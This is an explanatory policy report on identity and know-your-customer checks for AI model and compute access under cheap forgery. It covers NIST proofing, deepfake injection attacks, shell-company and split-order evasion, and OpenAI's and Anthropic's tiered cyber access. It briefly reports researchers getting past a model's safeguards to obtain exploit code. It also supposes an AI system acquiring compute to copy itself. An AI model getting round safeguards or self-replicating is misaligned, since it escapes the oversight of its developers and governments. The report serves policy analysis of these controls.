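# Can identity checks still control access to AI when documents, faces and voices can be forged?

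## What an identity check does in controlling access to AI

In an identity check, a company or public body establishes who a person or organisation is before serving them. Banks have long run such checks, called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, chiefly to keep criminals and terrorist groups from moving money. Since about 2020, AI companies, and more recently governments, have also used them to decide who may rent large amounts of computing power and who may use AI models capable enough to help someone break into computer systems or design a weapon. Most of these checks happen remotely. The customer photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two. Generative AI can now cheaply produce pictures of documents, videos of faces and copies of voices, which casts doubt on remote checks.

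### The controls that rely on identity

Much of the thinking about access to AI goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled service and never receive the model itself. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and answers requests over the internet, so it can set rules, monitor use and shut out people who break them. It loses that control if it publishes the model as a file, because anyone can then copy, alter and share it. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. An early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which approved users reached through a web page or an API, the channel through which software sends requests to a model.

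The arrangement has two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, while modification and reproduction controls stop the user from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. A developer can place use controls in the software or in the procedure around it. If it does not want its model to give medical diagnoses, it can remove medicine from the training data, or it can vet applicants and refuse those who want diagnoses. Identity checks are part of vetting. Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information about a technology is a poor way to separate good uses from bad ones, because a user who knows too little cannot use the technology at all, and one who knows enough to do good with it also knows enough to do harm. A service can instead treat different users differently. The obvious objection is that this concentrates power in the developers.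 Shevlane answers that governments could set the rules of access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, a rule that itself depends on checking identity documents.

Tiered access is structured access with more than one level. Everyone can use a general model with its safeguards on, and those who pass stronger checks get a more capable or less restricted one. This approach suits skills that are useful for both attack and defence. A request to find a flaw in a program can read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, so the developer checks who is asking. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) applies this reasoning to a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

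Know-your-customer (KYC) checks by compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, reach customers who train or run their own models and so never use another developer's API. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) responds to a gap in US export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China but still let Chinese customers rent the same chips through the cloud. In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Under the proposed scheme, a provider would have to identify any customer whose total computation passed a threshold, set at roughly the amount used for models such as GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out that total without looking at the customer's data. The customer is usually a company, so the provider would collect proof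 of incorporation, the names of directors, and the names, birth dates and ID numbers of the beneficial owners, who are the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it.

### The steps of a remote check

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines on identity proofing, which means establishing that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person presenting it. The guidelines are mainly for federal agencies, but the procedure they describe is close to the one a customer of an AI company goes through. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* divides the procedure into resolution (collecting enough evidence to single out one person), validation (confirming that the evidence is genuine and accurate) and verification (confirming that the evidence belongs to the applicant).

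An identity check begins with document capture. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to have a physical, government-issued photo ID in hand, and rules out photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's basic check for individuals who do security work also uses a photo of a government ID. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* call for the customer to photograph the document during the session (live capture), and for a test that a physical document is in front of the camera.

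Next, software or a trained employee tests the document's authenticity by examining the image for the right layout, security features such as holograms, and traces of tampering. If the document has a machine-readable strip or barcode, the software compares its data with the printed text, which can expose a forger who changed a birth date in one place but not the other. The provider also looks the details up in a database. The best source is the authority that issued the document, such as a state motor vehicle department; otherwise NIST accepts regulated data companies whose records trace back to such an authority. NIST adds a search of death records, because fraudsters can use dead people's identities. An invented person should fail the lookup however convincing the forged licence looks, but a forged licence that carries a real person's true details will pass.

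The face match then ties the document to the applicant by comparing the portrait on the document with a selfie. NIST allows the software to accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and to reject the right one at most once in 100. NIST's rules for logging in specify that this kind of false match rate describes an impostor who makes no effort to deceive, so the first limit doesn't measure how well the software resists a forger. Liveness detection is meant to stop forgers by testing whether a live person is in front of the camera. Nextgov's *Next digital identity testing at DHS to focus on ‘liveness’ detection* (2024) describes it as a guard against masks and photos of photos; the US Department of Homeland Security tests it separately from document authentication and face matching. Some systems only analyse the image, and others ask the applicant to move.

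An applicant who passes the identity check gets an account, and the provider links it to what NIST calls an authenticator, such as a password or a security key. After that, the provider ordinarily checks the authenticator rather than the identity of the person using it.

Voice plays a small part in the identity check itself. NIST lists voiceprints among the characteristics that software may compare with an official record, but forbids voice comparison for logging in. Voice matters more in phone calls outside the check, such as when an employee calls a customer back to confirm an unusual request, or when a customer who has lost a phone asks a support agent to help recover an account. A caller who persuades the agent with a cloned voice takes over an account that somebody else opened honestly.

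### Where forgeries enter

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) sorts attacks on document checks by the point at which the false material enters. In a presentation attack, it enters at capture, when the attacker holds a printed card or a screen showing a passport up to a real camera. An attacker can do the same at the selfie step with a mask or a photograph. The authenticity test and liveness detection are meant to catch these attacks.

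In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses or replaces the camera and feeds false or stolen images into the software that makes the comparison, so no physical object is needed. NIST's glossary entry *injection attack* gives as examples a falsified image of a document, a forged video of a user and a morphed image, which blends two faces. The same deepfake video can be used in a presentation attack, by playing it on a screen held in front of the phone, or in an injection attack, by inserting it into the data stream.

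A photograph of a screen tends to show interference patterns, and a photograph of a print shows the printer's dots. Das and colleagues point out that detectors that look for such marks may miss an injected image, because nobody printed or re-photographed it. The provider therefore needs some assurance that the pictures came from a real camera. NIST requires technical controls for this, but concedes that every type of remote identity proofing is in some way vulnerable to injection, including a live video call with a trained employee.

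### What a check is meant to achieve

Anthropic says it verifies customers' identities to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. Reasons like these cover at least five aims, which differ in how much a provider has to know about the customer.

A provider needs to know its customers' names to apply government sanctions lists or the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American firms may not freely export. If the customer is a company, the provider also needs to know who owns it, because shell companies have long helped people hide illicit activity from US financial regulators, as Egan and Heim recount. Tracing misuse to a person also requires a name. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers' records could help investigators after an incident by linking usage to real-world actors. Proof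 that two accounts share an owner is useful to the police, but it does not identify the owner.

To enforce a ban, the developer only has to recognise that an applicant is someone it has already banned. It doesn't need to know the person's name. NIST describes a method in which software compares a new applicant's face with all the faces already on file, to find anyone who enrolled before, "possibly under a different name". A member of staff must review each match before the provider turns anyone away, because the match may be a twin.

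Linking activity across accounts also requires only uniqueness, at least within one company. Banks learned the value of such linking when US law made them report transactions above $10,000 and customers began splitting large sums into smaller ones. Egan and Heim expect AI developers with something to hide to split large training projects in the same way, and propose making compute providers responsible for detecting when one entity poses as several customers. Shevlane suggests query quotas as a defence against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, but a per-user quota does not stop someone who can open a hundred accounts. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many separate users. Linking activity between companies is harder because two providers can match their records only if they hold a common identifier, and the most readily available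 one is a legal name.

Whether deterrence requires identification depends on what the user fears. A uniqueness check is enough to deter users who fear losing access, because it stops them from opening new accounts after a ban. Users who fear prosecution will be deterred only if the provider can name them. Experience in banking suggests that identification also leads people to hide. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, banks reported far more transactions and, according to Egan and Heim, customers became more evasive.

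Forgery undermines some of these aims more than others. An attacker can get past a sanctions list with any plausible name that is not on it, but to evade a ban enforced by face search, he needs a new face each time he returns. A stolen identity does the most harm to tracing, because it leads investigators to an innocent person.

### Three questions a check can answer or fail to answer

The word "verified" can cover up to three separate facts about a customer, and NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* shows how the check on each can fail by itself.

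An identity check is partly meant to establish whether the claimed identity is real. An attacker may have fabricated evidence for a person who does not exist, which NIST calls synthetic identity fraud. The authenticity test and the database lookup address this risk.

An identity check must establish whether the person present owns the identity they claim. A thief with a stolen passport presents a real identity, and the document will pass any test of authenticity. Only face matching and liveness detection can stop the thief. One of NIST's examples, a deepfake video of the person pictured on a stolen driving licence, is an attempt to defeat both.

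The person who passes an identity check may not be the one who will use the service. NIST describes a victim who goes through identity proofing at the request of an attacker posing as an employer. The victim's document and face are genuine, but the attacker ends up with the account. A straw account holder knowingly passes the check so that someone else can use the account. Resellers, who pass other people's requests to a model through accounts they control, create the same problem on a larger scale, as do firms that sublet computing power. OpenAI acknowledges a milder form of the problem when it warns that it may have less direct visibility into users who reach its models through third-party platforms.

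NIST's guidelines state that identity proofing is meant to settle the first two questions, which generative AI makes harder to answer. A provider can get the third wrong even when nothing is forged, so it could detect every false document and face and still not know who was typing.

### The main positions

The dispute over what to do has produced seven main positions, several of which are compatible.

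- Compute providers should check who rents computing power on the scale of frontier training, since few customers need that much and a provider can cut them off at any time.
- Developers should give verified users more access to AI models, because restrictions aimed at attackers also hold back the people who defend against them.
- Cheap forgery has already broken remote identity checks, and a verified name now proves little.
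- Providers can strengthen their checks, for instance with documents that carry the issuer's digital signature, and need not abandon them.
- Proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real and distinct human without saying which one, should take the place of identity.
- Governments should control chips and the workloads that run on them, whoever the customer is.
- Developers should build safeguards that apply to every user of a model, so that less depends on knowing who is asking.

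## The case for checking who rents computing power

Training one of the most capable AI models takes a data centre with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Most AI developers cannot afford to build one, so they rent computing power from compute providers. Egan and Heim want the US government to work through these providers, which can identify the few customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model, report the worrying ones, and cut them off if the government orders it.

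Egan and Heim think checking who rents computing power is more precise than controlling chip exports. Once a chip has left the country, the US government cannot recall it or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster. Rented chips stay under the provider's control. They still opposed a July 2023 bill that would have banned customers in China from renting controlled chips. They expected American companies to lose market share under a ban while Chinese developers built their own capacity or found it elsewhere. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would first identify who was renting, and the government could then restrict particular customers.

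Heim and colleagues argue more broadly that compute providers can give governments a second source of information about frontier training. Governments now learn about it mostly from the AI companies themselves, which have growing reasons to obscure what they are doing. The paper compares compute providers to airlines, which governments already require to verify passengers, keep records and refuse boarding. The comparison is weaker where the provider and the developer are partners, as Microsoft and OpenAI were, or the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, although a company would then in effect be reporting on itself.

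### How the scheme would work

Egan and Heim's GPT-4-level threshold would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. A provider cannot always know in advance how much computing power a customer will use, so it would keep a running total, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim doubt that many customers would reach it unexpectedly. Chips are scarce, orders for thousands of them usually go through a sales team, and a provider may already look into a customer who is about to owe it tens of millions of dollars. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it.

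The provider would collect the customer's incorporation papers, owners' details, registered address and tax number, a short account of what the computation is for and, where relevant, details of anyone the customer sublets to. It would check this information against government registries at home and abroad. Egan and Heim expect little trouble collecting the information, because companies have usually given it to their banks already.

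The provider would report only customers who match a high-risk profile defined by the government. Some of the suggested warning signs come from documents, such as a director's post at a research institution in a country of concern. Others come from conduct, which forged papers do little to hide. These include internet addresses in such a country, heavy data traffic to or from it, funding from an unclear source, or a request for far more computation than today's leading models need. The provider would also keep a record of whom it served and whom it refused.

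None of this requires the provider to read the customer's code or data. The provider knows how many hours it bills, and the customer's order specifies the type of chip and how the chips are networked. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's work. Egan and Heim expected industry to oppose any rule that seriously weakened such privacy. Without seeing the work, however, a provider cannot easily confirm what a customer says the chips are for. Heim and colleagues think that billing and basic technical data can probably distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but concede that a provider cannot tell from these data what went into the training.

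### What a frontier order costs

A provider can better afford thorough checks on larger orders. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting requirement at training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. Finishing it in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips running at once.

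| Total operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $139,000 |

Rental prices change, but the largest order would still cost $69 million at half the price and $278 million at double. The real bill may be higher because developers make repeated attempts, and Egan and Heim estimate that total computing use is two to four times that of the training run.

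If the provider spends $100,000 on lawyers, registry searches and a visit to the customer's offices, that is less than 0.1% of the value of the order. Banks cannot spend nearly that much on each account, but their checks are still expensive in total. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

A forged selfie does little to defeat this kind of check, because the provider is assessing a company. It checks whether the company exists, who owns it, where its money comes from, and whether it has the staff and premises of an organisation that could train a frontier model. A director's photograph is one item in the file, and for an order this large the provider can ask to meet the director.

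### The rules in the United States

On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer (KYC) rules for companies that rent out servers, storage and networks, a business known as "infrastructure as a service". The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the order as a response to malicious cyber actors who use such services.

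Three years later, the bureau's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, a summary by trade lawyers, providers and their foreign resellers would each have to maintain a customer identification programme. They would also have to report any foreign person they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, a duty that came from Biden's 2023 order.

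The proposal covers more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme because its identity checks have no compute threshold. They would apply to a small web host's foreign customers as well as to a laboratory renting 30,000 chips. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a trade group's response, describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized businesses. Egan and Heim had in mind a few very large providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks on everyone and full checks above the threshold.

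The proposal also leaves out American customers. Heim and colleagues would include them at frontier scale, because a domestic developer can also build a dangerous model. Exempting Americans also creates a practical problem, because a provider must first find out who is foreign, and a customer with something to hide will claim to be American.

Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce did regulate cloud access in November 2026, but it amended the export regulations rather than the part of the federal code that the 2024 proposal would have changed.

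Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap in export law by letting the department require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, where it awaited action, according to Latham & Watkins. At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described it as moving through Congress.

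The act would give Commerce a new power, but no provider would have to check a customer until Commerce wrote rules. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

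The bureau's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), builds on existing chip controls. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres, foreign chip foundries and exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from those places. A data centre that already serves such companies has 90 days to obtain a licence.

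Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed in US export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. On the assumptions used above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier training. The rule measures the capacity a customer can use at once, whereas Egan and Heim would count the total used.

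The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule requires a form of know-your-customer check on corporate ownership. The licence covers the movement of chips, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as remote computing through data centres in third countries. The Remote Access Security Act would probably still matter for chips that stay in the United States.

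In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed China, the European Union and the United Kingdom among the jurisdictions outside the United States that were trying to impose reporting duties on AI firms and compute providers. The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, but crossing it creates duties for the model's developer, not for the company that rents out the chips.

### Ways around the checks

A customer whom the rules would bar can set up a shell company and rent through it. Egan and Heim expect determined actors to try this. They hoped it would be made harder by a US rule, due to begin in January 2024, that required companies to disclose their real owners to the Treasury. That safeguard is weaker now, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also suggest that government investigators carry out spot checks on customers, which is feasible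 while there are few customers to check. A shell company that wants to train a frontier model must also explain the source of the $139 million it needs.

A Chinese developer could also rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. A search of the US Entity List will miss the subsidiary if it isn't listed. The November 2026 rule addresses this by checking the ultimate parent, and it adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. The parent test works well if a corporate group records its ownership honestly, but if the group hides its parent, the test depends on how well someone investigates.

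Providers in countries without such rules are harder to reach. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move their work to places with less oversight. Egan and Heim would begin with diplomacy but note that the US government could withhold chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. The November rule also lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

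Customers can also split their orders. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a developer could place an order of about $14 million with each of ten providers and stay well below the threshold at each. Splitting a large training run is technically harder, because the chips exchange data constantly and developers prefer a single, closely connected cluster. Egan and Heim also want providers to compare records. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, but American authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two providers identify their shared customers without revealing the others.

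That method finds only matching entries. Ten shell companies with different names and different owners on paper produce no match, so a provider that cannot identify their real owners will not detect a split order either. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to divide a customer's chips between connected sites. The rule is less effective against a customer who rents from unconnected sites.

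Some dangerous work does not require renting computing power on the scale used for frontier models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models raise concerns about biochemical weapons or make targeted cyberattacks easier. They would leave such models to other safeguards, such as intelligence monitoring, because a threshold low enough to catch them would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful. Their scheme also does not cover running finished models. Someone who downloads a capable model and rents a few dozen chips to run it would stay far below the threshold. A training run of 10²³ operations costs about $139,000, and an individual could pay for many smaller jobs with a credit card. No provider will visit the offices of such a small customer, so it has to rely on a photographed licence and a selfie.

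The threshold also needs constant revision. Egan and Heim reported that the computation used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace the largest runs would be 8 to 64 times bigger after three years, and a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would cover many more customers than the original handful. Raising it would keep the number small. But there is also a reason to lower it, because better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They suggest that an expert panel adjust the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. Egan and Heim also want regular reviews, but reviews cannot remove the conflict. Raising the threshold to keep up with the largest training runs would eventually exempt models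 as dangerous as those it was meant to catch, while lowering it as training becomes more efficient would mean checking many more customers.

### What generative AI changes in company checks

Generative AI also threatens checks on companies, though it affects different evidence. A certificate of incorporation is fairly safe because the provider can look the company up in the official register. But the provider can't check much of the rest of the file against a register, including letters from investors, leases, research plans and staff biographies. Generative AI can produce all of these quickly and keep them consistent, which makes it easier to pass off an empty company as a working AI laboratory. Checking the register also doesn't protect against a properly registered company with a hired director, since nothing in its entry is forged.

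Video calls are another weak point, because deepfakes let one person appear to a sales team as several employees. An impostor can also pose as an employee of an approved customer and ask for more chips or login details. The provider can call back on a number it already holds, require an in-person meeting, or accept payment only from an account in the company's name at a regulated bank. These precautions cost little compared with the order. However, the bank may have checked the company remotely, in which case the provider would be relying on any mistake the bank made.

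Egan and Heim also consider that an AI system might try to acquire computing power to copy itself, so they want providers to make sure that a legitimate legal entity is behind each customer. An AI system would struggle to produce a registered company whose directors attend a meeting. It could more easily open a small account that requires only an uploaded document and a face on a screen, and Egan and Heim's full checks would not cover an account that small.

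## The case for giving verified users more access to AI models

Most people who use AI never rent chips, so checks by compute providers do not cover them. OpenAI and Anthropic now give some users more help with computer security than others, based partly on identity checks.

### The argument from dual use

The argument starts with requests that could come from either a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same is true in biology, where a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous may both ask how a virus escapes immunity.

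Refusing everyone hinders defenders. Many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block harmful requests, and sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" catches more attackers but also blocks more programmers doing harmless work. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. A developer that wants to help defenders can narrow the margin for everyone, or only for people it has some reason to trust.

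OpenAI also argues that restrictions can only delay attackers, because it expects other companies to soon release models with similar hacking skills, including models that anyone can download. It wants defenders to use the delay to find and fix flaws. This works better for software than for biology, because a programmer can often release a fix within days, while a vaccine takes months or years.

OpenAI says access should depend on who is using the model and how they use it. An identity check only helps establish who the user is.

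### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would face fewer obstacles in security work. OpenAI invited a limited set of organisations to use more permissive models.

In April OpenAI added tiers to the programme and announced that it would expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps defenders examine suspected malware. OpenAI first offered it to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

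OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the effect of the tiers with a published flaw in a common web framework. When a user asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered ways to detect affected software. The same model wrote the demonstration for a user with trusted access but declined to try it on a live server, which GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to accept more requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more skilled.

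That changed in August, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two new tiers and a model with extra training in security tasks. Daybreak Blue removed system-level safeguards from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red added the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested how often each arrangement would respond to requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

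| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The figures come from OpenAI's own test and measure how often the models complied, not how good their answers were. They still show what a forger could gain. Using a false passport to get into Daybreak Blue would have raised the completion rate on these requests by half a percentage point, while getting into Daybreak Red would have raised it by more than 93 points. Blue makes a larger difference to ordinary work such as reviewing code, so a forger would gain something there too, but most of the help that OpenAI considers dangerous requires access to Red.

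The models then became more capable. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In November the company introduced a specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a few approved customers could use it at first, because of the damage it could do if misused.

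### What OpenAI's tiers require at the end of 2026

OpenAI's current help pages set out four levels of access.

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older general models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
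| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with separate approval | The GPT-6 Cyber model |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before starting the identity check, OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device needed to log in. The key must hold a credential that nobody can copy to another device. This makes it hard for a thief to take over a verified account remotely, but it does not stop the owner from handing over the key. An applicant who fails the check may get another attempt, but support staff cannot overrule or explain the result. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access and told them to apply again.

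Organisations go through a different procedure, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes. Persona, an identity verification company, first checks the business. OpenAI then reviews whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, and may ask about its security work and its planned use of the model. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins in one place. By default, OpenAI also limits API requests for GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses. An administrator at the customer chooses which employees get access, so OpenAI relies on the employer to know who they are.

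Verified individuals can now get less access to OpenAI's models than they could in the summer. In August, OpenAI offered both its Blue and Red tiers to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, though some have access as exceptions. Blue does not reduce refusals on the GPT-6.2 models, so a verified individual using OpenAI's newest general models gets the same safeguards as everyone else.

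OpenAI also limits access where it cannot see what customers do. Some businesses have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers, so it would know who they are but have little evidence of how they used the model. In April it warned that these customers might face limits on the permissive models. Approval for Daybreak does not currently include Zero Data Retention, and customers who have Zero Data Retention generally need an additional system, Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

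The same concern explains why customers may not resell Daybreak or build it into a product for outsiders. OpenAI would otherwise be serving people it had never reviewed. It also sells access through Amazon's cloud, but customers there must still enrol in Daybreak (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

### Anthropic's narrower release

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release and at first gave it to a much shorter list of about 40 organisations in April 2026. That month, OpenAI promised instead to rely on objective criteria and automated checks to decide who gets access. Axios quotes Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

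Anthropic shares its Mythos models for defensive work through Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It widened access to more than 150 organisations in early June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Because there are so few partners, Anthropic can assess each one directly, as a compute provider can with a frontier-scale customer. Forged passports and selfies therefore matter little, but most defenders are left out.

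On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer. The two companies' policies have since grown more alike. Each offers the public a general model that refuses much security work and reserves its most permissive model for organisations it has approved.

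OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they check individuals. OpenAI's check for Daybreak Blue lets a user apply for extra access. Anthropic may ask for identification when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for safety and legal reasons. In April an Anthropic spokesperson said the policy applied to a "small number of cases" in which the company saw signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In those cases, the check helps Anthropic decide whether users keep the access they already have, and the company may still ban users who pass.

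Persona collects and stores the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example in an appeal. Someone who verifies an organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own photo ID, and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic requires a physical document, so it does not accept mobile driving licences, even though these can carry a digital signature from the issuer that software can check, which a photograph of a plastic card lacks. OpenAI's general verification process also rejects scans, screenshots and digital copies. Because both companies use Persona for some checks, a technique that defeated Persona's software could affect both.

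### The June 2026 order

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Blocking only foreign nationals would have required Anthropic to know which users were foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day and left its other models running.

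Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which cites Fortune. Anthropic replied that the method revealed nothing special about its new models. In its own tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

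The order's legal basis was unusual. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. The letter treated access through an API as an export. This contradicted the department's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and relied on a power that the pending Remote Access Security Act was meant to grant. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

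Anthropic could not have sorted its users by nationality that evening. It later wrote that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its statements do not make clear whether it could have sorted them with several weeks' notice.

Anthropic's existing identity checks would have been little help. It had asked only a small number of users for identification, and it accepted driving licences, which do not generally prove citizenship. It could learn little from a business account about the nationality of the employees who used it. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order, which also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, so it would have had to check passports remotely and on that scale. Anyone it meant to exclude would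 have had a reason to send a forged American passport or borrow a real one.

The shutdown also took the models away from American defenders. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the order. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

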